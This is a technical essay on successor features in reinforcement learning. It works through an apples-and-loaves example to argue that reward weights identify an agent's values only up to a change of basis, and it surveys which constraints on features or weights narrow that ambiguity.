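# Successor features and agents' values: non-unique factorizations and the limits of the feature span

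## Successor features and the claim that reward weights show an agent's values

Successor features are a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. The technique splits the agent's estimate of how good an action is into a prediction of what the agent will encounter after taking the action and a list of weights for how much each of those things is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues proposed the split in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) so that an agent could keep its predictions and change only the weights when the task changes but the surroundings don't.

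Since then, researchers have also interpreted the weights, in simulated agents and, more recently, in mice. If the weights record how much each feature is worth to the agent, they seem to summarize its values, meaning what it cares about and how much. Whether this interpretation is sound depends on details of the split between features and weights that hardly matter for the split's original purpose.

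### Splitting the Q-function

At each step, the agent is in a state s and picks an available action a. Its policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The action yields a number, the reward, and leads to a new state, possibly at random. The probabilities of moving to each new state are the environment's "dynamics". A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and then following π. Textbooks call Q a "value function", which can mislead here because a forecast of reward doesn't by itself show what the agent cares about.

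Now describe each step by a vector of d numbers, the base features φ. They might count the apples and the loaves of bread that the agent picks up on that step. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, r = φ·w: multiply each feature by its weight and add up. The d numbers in w are the reward weights. With subscripts counting steps, and E standing for the average over whatever may happen after action a in state s while the agent follows π, the split takes three lines:

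Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …]

= E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The last line uses only the fact that w is the same at every step, so it can be moved outside the sum. The remaining factor is ψ, the successor features, defined as the expected discounted sum of future base features under π. Each component of ψ is the expected amount of one feature the agent will encounter, with later amounts counting for less.

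The agent doesn't have to add up an endless series to find ψ, because ψ obeys a Bellman equation, a rule that ties the forecast at one step to the forecast at the next:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, a′)]

Here φ describes the current step, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action π picks there. The Q-function satisfies the same equation with the reward in place of φ. So, as Barreto and colleagues point out, any method that can learn Q can in principle learn ψ. Finding w is easier still if the agent sees its rewards, because it can regress reward on features.

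Any single reward function can satisfy the assumption r = φ·w. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can always take the reward itself as the only feature and set its weight to 1. This factorization is valid, but its weight is useless as a description of anyone's values, because any meaning w has comes from the choice of φ.

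Successor features extend the successor representation, a table of the expected discounted number of visits to every state, from every starting point, under a given policy. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, on the principle that an agent should treat two states alike to the extent that similar states follow them. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, write it over pairs of states and actions as M = (I − γP)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and P holds the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under the policy. Then Q = Mw, where w lists the expected reward of every pair. Successor features reduce to this table when there is one base feature per pair, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. With only a few features, the method also works when there are too many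 states to list.

### Apples and loaves

A very small example is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. From a start state an agent goes left or right. The left room offers one apple or one loaf, and the agent may take only one of them. The right room gives a platter of 0.6 apple and 0.6 loaf. The episode then ends. The base features count (apples, loaves), the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward weights are w = (2, 1). For the agent's best policy the numbers are these:

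| State | Action | φ on this step | ψ | Q = ψ·w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | take the apple | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Left room | take the loaf | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Right room | take the platter | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 |
| Start | go left | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| Start | go right | (0, 0) | (0.54, 0.54) | 1.62 |

The two rows for the start state follow from the others by the Bellman equation. Walking left yields no food on that step, and the apple comes one step later, so ψ = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The agent goes left and takes the apple because the value of going left is higher by 0.18.

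In this example, the weights w = (2, 1) mean that the agent likes apples twice as much as loaves. We can conclude this only because the example stipulates both the features and the weights. An observer who had to infer them from the last column, or from the agent's walk to the left room, would have much less basis for that conclusion.

In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, a plain-language account from DeepMind, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) give the example of a commuter who stops at a café. One route has length 4, coffee rated 3 stars and food rated 5. On a morning when the commuter is late and has already eaten, the weights on distance, coffee and food are −1.5, 1 and 0, and the route scores −3. On a hungry morning the food weight rises to 1 and the same route scores 2. The commuter has learned nothing new about the route. Only the food weight has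 changed, and it's natural to describe that weight as a preference.

### From "taste" to values

The first paper on successor features already describes the reward weights w in terms of preference, but more loosely than later usage suggests. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that finds water or food more desirable as it grows thirsty or hungry, and they suggest that w might reflect "the taste of the agent" at a given time. They then describe a producer whose goods change in price, with w as the price list, and add that a weight may indicate how available a feature is as well as how desirable. Only the animal example supports treating w as the agent's values, because prices are facts about a market and availability is a fact about the environment.

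Later papers mostly kept the language of preferences. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) write that each element of w can count as a "preference" for its feature, and they call w both a "preference vector" and a "task". *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes w as "feature preferences for the current task". "Preference" is harmless shorthand in these works because the researchers wrote the reward function and chose features with obvious meanings, such as picking up an item of a certain type.

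In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) study an agent that watches others act without seeing their rewards. They infer the base features, and each demonstrator's successor features and weights w, from behaviour alone. They hold that the direction of w indicates a demonstrator's goal, because it shows how rewarding the demonstrator finds each feature relative to the rest, and that the length of w can capture how greedily the demonstrator pursues that goal. Length matters because their model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q). In the left room, an agent with w = (2, 1) would take the apple about 73% of the time, while one with w = (20, 10) would take it practically always. *Basis for Intentions* (2022), which also infers rewards from behaviour, likewise uses "task", "goal" and "preferences" interchangeably for w.

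Two applications from October 2026 get their weights from different sources. One, *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), inferred a "preference vector" for each mouse in pairs that had to reach the same zone to earn a reward. In each pair, one animal led and the other followed. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position, whereas the follower's rose steeply when the two animals were close. The paper concludes that the follower is motivated to stay near the leader, based on a comparison of five pairs (P = 0.026). Because many rewards are compatible with the same behaviour, it presents the inferred reward as representative rather than as the unique true one.

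In *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, by contrast, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) set their weights by hand. They scored players' actions in 95 Japanese league matches on three features: the value of a shot (weighted 1.0), the loss of possession without a shot (−0.5), and the ball being in the attacking third of the pitch (0.2). In one situation, raising the attacking-third weight to 1.0 changed a player's highest-valued move from backward-right to forward-right. Ide and colleagues call such alternative weights "tactical preferences". These are the analyst's preferences, because the weights were not inferred from any footballer's behaviour.

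Successor features work well for transfer, but that doesn't settle how to interpret their reward weights. In the main navigation experiment of Barreto and colleagues, an agent collected objects of three classes through 250 tasks, and the rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps. Agents with successor features achieved more than twice the average return of the better of two rival methods. Some were given features that predicted the reward exactly, while others learned their features from the data of the first 20 tasks and seemed to reach good performance sooner. Transfer requires only that the product ψ·w be correct, so high returns can't show that w is correct on its own, as it must be if we are to infer the agent's values from it.

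### Three claims inside the reading

"The weights are the agent's values" runs together three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Each weight measures how much the agent values that feature, relative to the others (the weight claim).
2. The features cover everything that the agent values (the coverage claim).
3. The successor features describe the world, and the weights describe the agent's values (the separation claim).

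The claim about weights has to be about their relative size, because doubling every weight doubles every Q-value without changing the best policy. For this reason, Alver and Precup consider only weight vectors of one fixed length. Weights of (2, 1) can therefore mean at most that an apple is worth two loaves to the agent. Even this reading can be wrong if the weights also reflect availability. Suppose the first feature marks reaching for the apple rather than getting it, and the apple is there only half the time. An agent that values the apple at 4 then has an expected reward of 2 for reaching, so its weight is 2, the same as for an agent that values the apple at 2 and gets it every time. Defining the features more carefully can fix that case. A harder problem is that different features with different weights can give exactly the same Q-function, so anyone who infers φ and w together needs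 a reason to prefer one pair.

The coverage claim sounds plausible because of the way people introduce features. In their DeepMind account, Barreto and colleagues describe them as the aspects of the world that the agent "cares about and keeps track of", though their commuter also tracks the quality of food on days when food doesn't matter. An extra feature does little harm, since its weight can be zero, but a missing one is a bigger problem. If the agent in the example also cared about quiet, the vector (2, 1) would have no place for it, and a fit to the agent's rewards might give apples some of the weight that belongs to quiet. The mice may be a real instance of this problem. Zhang and colleagues restricted the reward to separate functions of each animal's position and of the distance between them, because without some restriction the problem was "severely underconstrained". Their analysis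 might also assign a high reward for closeness to a follower that wanted only the food, and got it only when both animals stood in the same zone.

Successor features depend on the agent's policy, because the definition of ψ contains π, yet much of the literature seems to assert that they separate the environment's dynamics from the rewards. Barreto and colleagues write that their representation decouples the two, and *Basis for Intentions* describes the features in the split as representing the environment's transition dynamics. But Barreto and colleagues also describe successor features as a summary of the dynamics "induced by π", and Côté-Gauthier and colleagues state that ψ changes whenever π does. In the example, ψ for going left is (0.9, 0) only because the agent will take the apple when it gets there, and it will take the apple because of its weights. In Filos and colleagues' method,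 all the demonstrators share the base features, but each has its own successor features.

More modestly, the split lets one calculate a fixed policy's value under a new reward by changing w. Ide and colleagues estimated ψ from the play they observed, kept it fixed when they changed the weights, and called the result a sensitivity analysis rather than a new estimate of the Q-function.

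## Why one Q-function fits many pairs of features and weights

The weights in the apples-and-loaves example were (2, 1) because the features counted apples and loaves. Someone else could describe the same food by the number of loaves and the total number of items. This description loses nothing, since the number of apples is the total minus the loaves. But to give the same rewards, the weights now have to be (−1, 2). An apple adds one item and no loaf, so its reward is 2. A loaf adds one item and one loaf, so its reward is 2 − 1 = 1. The Q-values come out the same too:

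| Action | ψ for (apples, loaves) | ψ for (loaves, items) | Q from either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Take the loaf | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Take the platter | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.8 |
| Go left | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 1.8 |
| Go right | (0.54, 0.54) | (0.54, 1.08) | 1.62 |

The agent would choose a loaf over nothing, so treating (−1, 2) as its values would wrongly suggest that it dislikes loaves. The −1 is the change in reward when the number of loaves goes up by one and the total stays the same, which happens when a loaf replaces an apple. In general, a weight measures the effect of its feature with all the other features held fixed, so it depends on what those other features are. The loaf count is the same feature in both descriptions, but its weight changes sign because the other feature is different.

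### The general rule

A change of basis takes any invertible d-by-d matrix A and replaces the base features φ with Aφ, so that each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones. It also replaces ψ with Aψ and w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. In the example, A has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1).

The rewards stay the same because a matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other if one transposes it:

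(Aφ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = φ·(AᵀA⁻ᵀw) = φ·w = r

The same line with ψ in place of φ shows that every Q-value stays the same. The new successor features also satisfy the Bellman equation for the new base features, because A is a constant and can move inside the average:

Aψ(s, a) = A E[φ + γψ(s′, a′)] = E[Aφ + γAψ(s′, a′)]

So Aψ is the successor feature vector for Aφ under the same policy. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, whether for one policy or across several stored policies, acts as before. If a multi-task agent takes the weights as an input, converting that input to the new weights preserves its behaviour on every task.

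A has d² entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix, so two features leave four free numbers. Filos and colleagues used 4 to 64 learned features, depending on the environment, which leaves 16 to 4,096. Since w has only d entries, most of this freedom can change the features without changing the weights. Two agents can therefore have identical weights on features that mean different things. For example, the weights (2, 1) also fit if the two features are the total number of items and the negative of the number of loaves.

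### What a change of basis alters

The sign of a weight can change, as in the loaves example. A change of units is enough to change a weight's size and its rank among the others. If the second feature counts loaves in hundreds, the weights become (2, 100), and loaves seem to matter far more than apples.

Sparsity, the number of zero weights, also changes with the choice of features. An agent that wants only apples has weights (1, 0) on apples and loaves, but (−1, 1) on loaves and items. The second vector looks like a trade-off between two concerns, though the agent has only one.

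Comparisons between agents can go wrong in the same way, even when all the agents are described with the same features. Take one agent with weights (2, 1) on apples and loaves and another with (1, 2). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0.8. If the features are loaves and total items instead, the weights become (−1, 2) and (1, 1), and the similarity falls to 0.32. So whether two agents have "similar values" by this measure depends on the choice of features. Filos and colleagues prove a limit on how far their agent can fall short on a new task, and this limit grows with the distance between the new weights and those of the nearest demonstrator. That distance also depends on the choice of features, but their proof starts from the largest difference between the two reward functions, which is the same whichever features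 are used.

Several things survive every change of basis:

- **The reward for each outcome.** An apple is worth 2 and a loaf 1 under both descriptions.
- **Q-values and the differences between them.** Going left beats going right by 0.18.
- **The span.** Any pair of rewards for an apple and a loaf is expressible with either set of features.
- **Linear relations between agents.** If one agent's weights are the sum of two others', they remain so when all three change basis together.

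If we know the rewards, we can therefore say that an apple is worth two loaves to this agent whichever basis we use, because we are comparing the rewards for two outcomes. But a claim like "the weight on loaves is negative" is sound only if we also give the full list of features.

This matters most when a neural network learns the features, because then nobody has chosen the list. Filos and colleagues tried to identify the learned features in a small grid world by plotting where each was active. One feature was most active at red coins, another at green and a third at yellow. These plots are useful evidence about the features, but a plot of the loaf count would look the same with either companion feature, even though its weight would be 1 in one case and −1 in the other.

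The same problem affects comparisons over time. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies environments whose dynamics keep changing, so both the base features and the successor features have to adapt. If such an agent's features drift during training, a weight can change sign even though the reward for every outcome stays the same.

### The reward as a feature

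If the first row of A is w, the first new feature is φ·w, which is the reward, and the new weights are (1, 0, …, 0). Barreto and colleagues allow such a feature in their original paper. In the example, the first feature would be the loaves plus twice the apples, the second would be the loaves, and the weights would be (1, 0).

The first component of ψ is now the Q-function. ψ was supposed to contain only predictions, but it now contains everything about the agent's preferences, and the weights only select the first component. This factorization lies at one end of a continuous range. For any two non-zero weight vectors, some invertible matrix turns one into the other. A weight vector without its features therefore reveals nothing about an agent, except that some outcomes are worth more or less than zero to it.

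This freedom is convenient for transfer between tasks. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) use the reward functions of a set of base tasks as the features. They show that if d of the base tasks are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest, then any reward function the original features can express is also a weighted sum of the base tasks' rewards. Each successor feature is then the ordinary Q-function of the current policy on one base task. In a three-dimensional environment seen through first-person images, the method produced very good policies for new tasks almost immediately.

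The weights in this scheme are the coefficients on the base tasks, not the values of individual objects. Suppose one base task gives a reward of 2 for an apple and 1 for a loaf, and the other gives 1 for an apple and 2 for a loaf. An agent that values an apple at 1 and a loaf at 0 then has the weights (2/3, −1/3).

### One task leaves even more freedom

So far, every alternative has come from a single matrix A, applied everywhere. With only one task and one policy, much stranger alternatives fit. Choose any non-zero w and any function ψ that satisfies ψ·w = Q, and define the base features by

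φ(s, a) = ψ(s, a) − γE[ψ(s′, a′)]

Then ψ satisfies the Bellman equation, because φ was constructed to make it do so. The rewards are also correct:

φ·w = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s′, a′)] = r(s, a)

So the Bellman equation, which appears to tie the successor features to the world, adds no constraint at all unless something else fixes φ.

Changing a single entry in the table can produce odd features, even if the weights on apples and loaves stay at (2, 1). If we replace ψ = (0.9, 0) for going left with (0, 1.8), the Q-value is still 1.8. The formula gives φ = (0, 1.8) − 0.9 × (1, 0) = (−0.9, 1.8), so the walk to the left room now yields 1.8 loaves and takes away 0.9 apples, for a total reward of zero. No change of basis could produce this, because the original features on that step were (0, 0), and multiplying them by any matrix gives zeros. The only reason to reject the new pair is that walking doesn't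 yield loaves, which we know from outside the Q-function.

The number of free parameters grows with the size of the environment. With N state-action pairs and d features, one task leaves N(d − 1) + d free parameters. That is 7 in the example, compared with 4 for a change of basis. With 1,000 state-action pairs and 64 features, it is 63,064.

Algorithms that learn features run into this problem in practice. In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove that a network that learns φ and ψ together by reducing the error in the Bellman equation can get that error to zero by outputting constants. With γ = 0.9, for example, it can set every feature to 0.1 and every successor feature to 1 in every state, which satisfies the equation exactly but makes the features useless for telling states apart. In a two-room grid world, the successor features of different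 states became nearly parallel under this training rule.

Chua and colleagues prevent the collapse by using the rewards. They fit w by regressing rewards on φ, and they train ψ only through the product ψ·w. The resulting agents matched or beat earlier methods in mazes and on simulated robots. They also argue that the method "ultimately produces true SFs", because its gradient is the usual successor-feature gradient projected onto w. That conclusion seems too strong, because the projection removes any error at right angles to w, so a network could make such errors and incur no loss. In the example, with the original features, the forecast (0, 1.8) for going left would incur the same loss as the correct (0.9, 0), since ψ·w is 1.8 for both.

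Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, make a similar choice to improve performance. Their agents learn a family of policies, one for each task vector z, with φ learned by a separate criterion. Since each policy needs only the number ψ·z, they train that number instead of the whole vector ψ, and they report better results. The Q-values can then be right even if the components of ψ don't predict the features they are supposed to.

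### How many tasks are enough

Sharing the same base features across several tasks considerably narrows the possible pairs of features and weights. The expected rewards form a matrix R with one row for each of the N state-action pairs and one column for each task. The base features form an N × d matrix Φ, and the tasks' weight vectors are the columns of a matrix W. The assumption that r = φ·w for every task then becomes R = ΦW.

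Suppose that the d features are linearly independent and that d of the tasks have linearly independent weight vectors. Now suppose that someone proposes another pair, Φ* and W*, with the same number of features and the same product R. The argument has three steps:

1. The columns of R span a space of dimension d. Every column of R is a weighted sum of the columns of Φ, and also of the columns of Φ*. Each of these matrices has only d columns, so both sets of columns span that same space.
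2. Each column of Φ* is therefore a unique weighted sum of the columns of Φ. Hence Φ* = ΦB for some invertible matrix B.
3. Substituting gives ΦBW* = ΦW. The columns of Φ are independent, so BW* = W, which means that W* = B⁻¹W.

With B = Aᵀ, this is exactly a change of basis. So d independent tasks are enough to rule out everything except A.

The argument starts from rewards, but it also works from Q-values if the policies and the dynamics are known, because the Bellman equation then recovers the expected rewards from each Q-function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the Q-function of a known policy determines the reward except for how it is distributed over the possible next states. Behaviour alone determines less because, for example, potential shaping can change the reward without changing the best policy. Once φ is fixed,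 the Bellman equation determines each policy's ψ, so ψ adds no further freedom.

In the example, a second agent with weights (1, 2) is enough to rule out the walk that yields 1.8 loaves and takes away 0.9 apples. The first agent would get zero reward for that step, as it should, but the second would get −0.9 + 3.6 = 2.7 just for walking left.

With fewer than d tasks, some of the stranger alternatives remain. If there are m tasks, all independent, the number of free choices is N(d − m) + dm. For 1,000 combinations and 64 features:

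| Independent tasks | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63,064 |
| 32 | 34,048 |
| 63 | 5,032 |
| 64 | 4,096 |

A 65th task would not reduce the number further, because the same A acts on the weights of every task. Results on learned features often leave the same ambiguity. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, proves under certain assumptions that one method recovers the true features up to a linear transformation.

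The proof also requires that there be no more features than are needed to represent the rewards. Filos and colleagues' grid world had coins in three colours, but the network had four features, two of which responded to yellow. If two features were exact copies, the rewards would determine only the sum of their weights. Even with the features fixed, weights of 2 and 0 would fit as well as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3.

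### Fitting the weights without depending on the basis

Given the features, the usual way to find the weights is least squares, which minimizes the average squared difference between r and φ·w. If C is the average of φφᵀ over the data, the solution is w = C⁻¹E[rφ]. After a change of basis, C becomes ACAᵀ and E[rφ] becomes AE[rφ], so the new solution is

(ACAᵀ)⁻¹AE[rφ] = A⁻ᵀC⁻¹E[rφ] = A⁻ᵀw

The new weights are the old weights expressed in the new basis, and the fitted reward is the same function as before. This holds even when no weighted sum of the features matches the reward exactly.

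*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) states that the Q-functions and policies that successor features recover depend only on the span of the features. Ollivier can therefore choose a basis in which C is the identity matrix, which simplifies the mathematics without loss of generality. A companion paper, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), adds that for a reward inside the span, the least-squares weights don't depend on how often each state appears in the data.

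Many practitioners add a penalty on the weights, and this breaks the invariance. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, while a sparsity penalty, also called an L1 penalty, applies to the sum of their absolute values. Suppose that an observer has seen one apple, with reward 2, and one loaf, with reward 1. The observer minimizes the total squared error, either alone, plus the sum of squared weights (ridge), or plus twice the sum of absolute weights (sparsity):

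| Method | Weights on (apples, loaves) | Implied reward for apple, loaf | Weights on (loaves, items) | Implied reward for apple, loaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, 1) | 2, 1 | (−1, 2) | 2, 1 |
| Ridge | (1, 0.5) | 1, 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Sparsity | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (0, 1) | 1, 1 |

Least squares gives the same rewards in both bases. Ridge makes an apple worth two loaves in the first basis and exactly one loaf in the second. The sparsity penalty makes a loaf worthless in the first basis and worth as much as an apple in the second. With either penalty, an agent that acted on the fitted rewards would go left using the first basis and right using the second, because a platter of 1.2 items would then seem better than a single apple.

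The penalties in this example are heavy, and their influence would shrink with plenty of data. But using any such penalty means assuming that small weights, or few nonzero ones, are more plausible in the chosen basis. Ridge gives the same fitted reward after a rotation or reflection of the features, but not after a general change of basis. A sparsity penalty preserves the fitted reward only when the features are reordered or their signs are flipped.

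Filos and colleagues put a sparsity penalty on their demonstrators' weights, with a coefficient of 0.05, to encourage features that capture separate things. They found that the penalty made the method more robust to the number of features but had little effect on overall performance. This is roughly what we would expect if the penalty mostly selects among pairs of features and weights with nearly the same product. When the features are learned too, a network can also reduce the penalty without changing any Q-value, by multiplying every feature by ten and dividing every weight by ten.

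Touati and colleagues dealt with the same problem of scale in forward-backward representations, a related method in which the product of two learned networks, F and B, approximates how often the agent will visit each state. Only the product is fixed, so F could grow while B shrank. To prevent this, they added a loss term that keeps the covariance of B close to the identity matrix.

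## Constraints that narrow the choice of features

With enough tasks, any rival description of the same rewards differs from the true one only by a change of basis, A. To interpret individual weights, we have to shrink the set of possible A's by requiring something more of the features or of the weights. Some requirements rule out much more than others. With 64 features, they compare like this:

| Requirement | Changes of basis left open | Free numbers | What the weights then show |
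|---|---|---|---|
| Features correct up to a linear map | any invertible A | 4,096 | almost nothing on their own |
| Orthonormal features | rotations and reflections | 2,016 | the length of w and the angle between two agents' weights |
| Independence, non-negativity or sparsity, with further assumptions | reordering and rescaling | 64 | which weights are zero, and how two agents compare on one feature |
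| Features named in advance | none | 0 | the sign and size of every weight |

### Recovering the state up to a linear map

In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues study contrastive successor features, a method that learns features without any rewards from the environment. The agent receives a random vector z of length 1, known as a skill, and learns to change its features in that direction. Its reward on each step is

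(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z

where o and o′ are its observations before and after the step. This has the usual form φ·w, with the change in φ as the base features and the skill as the weights. A second component, the critic, estimates from the two observations which skill the agent was following. It uses an inner product: the probability it gives each skill is proportional to the exponential of the expression above. The critic's errors train φ.

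Suppose that the environment has a true state s, such as the positions and joint angles of a simulated robot. Reizinger and colleagues prove that φ(o) = As, for one fixed matrix A, if the following assumptions hold:

- **The skills span the space.** Every d-dimensional vector is a weighted sum of skills, with coefficients that add up to 1.
- **State changes have a particular distribution.** Every change s′ − s has length 1. Under skill z, its probability is proportional to exp(κz·(s′ − s)), so changes cluster around z, and more tightly for larger κ. Over all skills together, the changes cover every direction evenly.
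- **The policies are diverse.** An ideal observer could tell from a state change which skill the agent was following.
- **Training succeeds.** The critic uses an inner product and reaches the best possible solution.
- **Observations lose nothing.** Different states never look the same.

To see why the map is linear, take two equally common skills, z₁ and z₂. After a given state change, the log ratio of their true probabilities is κ(z₁ − z₂)·(s′ − s). In the theorem, the critic can learn its own vector for each skill, v₁ and v₂, so its log ratio is (v₁ − v₂)·(φ(o′) − φ(o)). At the best solution, the two log ratios are equal for every pair of skills. Because the skills span the space, these equations make the change in φ a linear function of the change in s.

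The assumption about state changes is the most demanding, since a robot's state rarely changes by the same amount on every step. Reizinger and colleagues defend it by citing earlier measurements in which changes in the *learned* features had roughly the right distribution. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the assumption is about the true states.

They tested the theorem on simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the DeepMind Control suite. Three agents received the robot's state directly, and one saw a four-legged robot only through images. They fitted a linear map from the learned features to the true state and reported R², the share of the variation in the state that the map explains. R² was high when the agent received the state. With images, it was still high for the features but only moderate for changes in the features. The image test is more informative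 because an agent that receives the state could copy it, and the researchers had added connections to the network that make copying easier.

In one variation on the ant robot, the agent had only a few fixed skills, and both R² and exploration fell, as one would expect from the theorem. In another, the agent had too few features. R² fell again, but the agent still did well on new tasks, so good transfer is poor evidence that an agent has recovered the state.

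The guarantee is not quite enough for interpreting weights, because a linear fit gives an R² of 1 for any invertible A. If the true features counted apples and loaves, features that counted loaves and total items would also get a perfect score, although the weight on loaves would have the opposite sign. Impressively, the method achieves without rewards what otherwise takes d independent tasks, but it leaves the same ambiguity.

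### Few features in an unknown basis

Assuming that there are only a few features also leaves that ambiguity. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, infer time-varying rewards from an agent's policy. Many rewards explain the same policy, so they add an assumption to choose among them. One option is to assume that the reward is always a weighted sum of a few fixed features. A matrix with one column of rewards per time step then has low rank, meaning that all its columns are combinations of a few. They look for rewards that explain the policy and whose matrix has the smallest nuclear norm, a substitute for rank that is easier to minimize.

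Shehab and colleagues tested their method on an agent whose interest in two squares of a 5 × 5 grid, home and water, drifted over 50 steps. The method recovered both features and the drifting weights. Because the decomposition "is not unique", they aligned the recovered features with the true ones and re-expressed the weights in that basis before comparing them with the true values. They also standardized the weights to remove differences of shift and scale. This is a reasonable way to check the method, but someone studying an unfamiliar agent has no true features to align with. The standardized weights also show only when the interest in water rose and fell, not whether the agent wanted water more than home.

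The recovered reward function needed no alignment. In two altered grids, the best policy for the recovered reward predicted the true agent's moves almost as well as the best policy for the true reward. The average log-likelihoods were −1.252 for the recovered reward and −1.250 for the true reward in one grid, and −1.244 and −1.222 in the other.

The other option is to assume sparsity over time, meaning that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Given the exact policy, the method found all five switches in the reward. It found about one from 200,000 observed trajectories and needed 8 million to find all five reliably. This assumption narrows down the reward, but it doesn't select a basis.

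### Preventing collapse and requiring orthonormality

A network that learns features from images needs some constraint just to avoid the collapse to constant features described earlier. Besides training on rewards, Chua and colleagues rely on two design choices. The reward regression adjusts only w and treats the features as fixed, so only the error in the Q-values changes the features. The network also scales every feature vector to length 1.

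Agents that didn't treat the features as fixed learned badly in a four-room maze. Rival methods that required orthogonal features, or features from which a network could reconstruct the image, often learned more slowly. When random actions replaced the agent's choices in the maze at least 30% of the time, all the rival successor-feature methods failed on the second task.

Scaling every vector to length 1 also narrows the possible changes of basis, because only rotations and reflections keep all the feature vectors at length 1 if they point in enough different directions. The follow-up, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, recommends interpreting w as reward parameters that combine the learned features, not as an identifier of the task. This interpretation is suitably modest, since rotations alone can change every weight.

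Requiring orthonormal features leaves the same freedom. Orthonormality means that the average of φφᵀ over the data is the identity matrix, I. A change of basis A turns this average into AAᵀ, so A must satisfy AAᵀ = I, which makes it a rotation or a reflection. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) still trains a forward-backward representation with an orthonormality penalty.

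For such an A, the inverse transpose is A itself, so the weights rotate together with the features. The length of w, which equals the root-mean-square reward over the data, therefore stays the same. The cosine similarity between two agents' weights also stays the same, so with orthonormal features we can use it to measure how similar their rewards are, as long as we specify the data.

Individual weights remain arbitrary. Suppose the data contain single apples and single loaves equally often, so the two counts are orthonormal up to a common scale factor. A rotation by 45° gives the features (apples + loaves)/√2 and (loaves − apples)/√2, and the weights (2, 1) become (2.12, −0.71). An apple is still worth 2 and a loaf 1, but the second feature has a negative weight even though it rises with every loaf.

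Researchers can remove the rotations by giving the features an order. The Laplacian representation uses features that change as slowly as possible from one state to the next. The standard objective weights these features equally, so any rotation of them scores just as well. *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) gives them unequal coefficients and proves that the best solution is then unique except for signs. A lemma in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) explains why unequal values help. If a diagonal matrix has distinct positive entries, the only rotations and reflections that keep it diagonal are those that swap axes or flip their signs. But training may not find the unique solution. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (2023) shows that rotated solutions are still equilibrium points of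 gradient descent under the unequal coefficients, and proposes a different objective.

Even a unique basis may be the wrong one for describing values. The connections between the rooms determine which features change slowly, regardless of what anyone wants. The undetermined sign is also a problem, because it decides whether a weight looks like a liking or a dislike.

### Independence, non-negativity and sparse weights

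Requiring features to be statistically independent can narrow the choice more than requiring them to be orthonormal, because orthonormality restricts only the averages of their products. If the true features are independent and not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover them from a linear mixture, up to order and scale. It fails for Gaussian features because independent Gaussian features with equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation. Independence is a strong assumption for things an agent might value, though, since food, warmth and company often occur together.

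Requiring features to be non-negative narrows the choice when the features are counts. If each feature sometimes occurs alone, as when the agent takes only an apple, every entry of A must be at least zero, because the new features Aφ can't be negative on those steps. If each new feature also sometimes occurs alone, every entry of A⁻¹ must be at least zero too. The only matrices that satisfy both requirements reorder the features and rescale them by positive factors, so the signs of the weights are fixed. Loaves and total items don't meet the condition that each feature sometimes occurs alone, because every loaf is also an item. But apples and loaves wouldn't meet it either if loaves came only on platters with apples.

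One can also require the weights to be sparse, on the assumption that each task depends on only a few features. If we write the rewards R as the product of features Φ and weights W, so that R = ΦW, finding a sparse W is an instance of complete dictionary learning. *BLISS* (2026) describes conditions under which the solution is unique up to order and scale.

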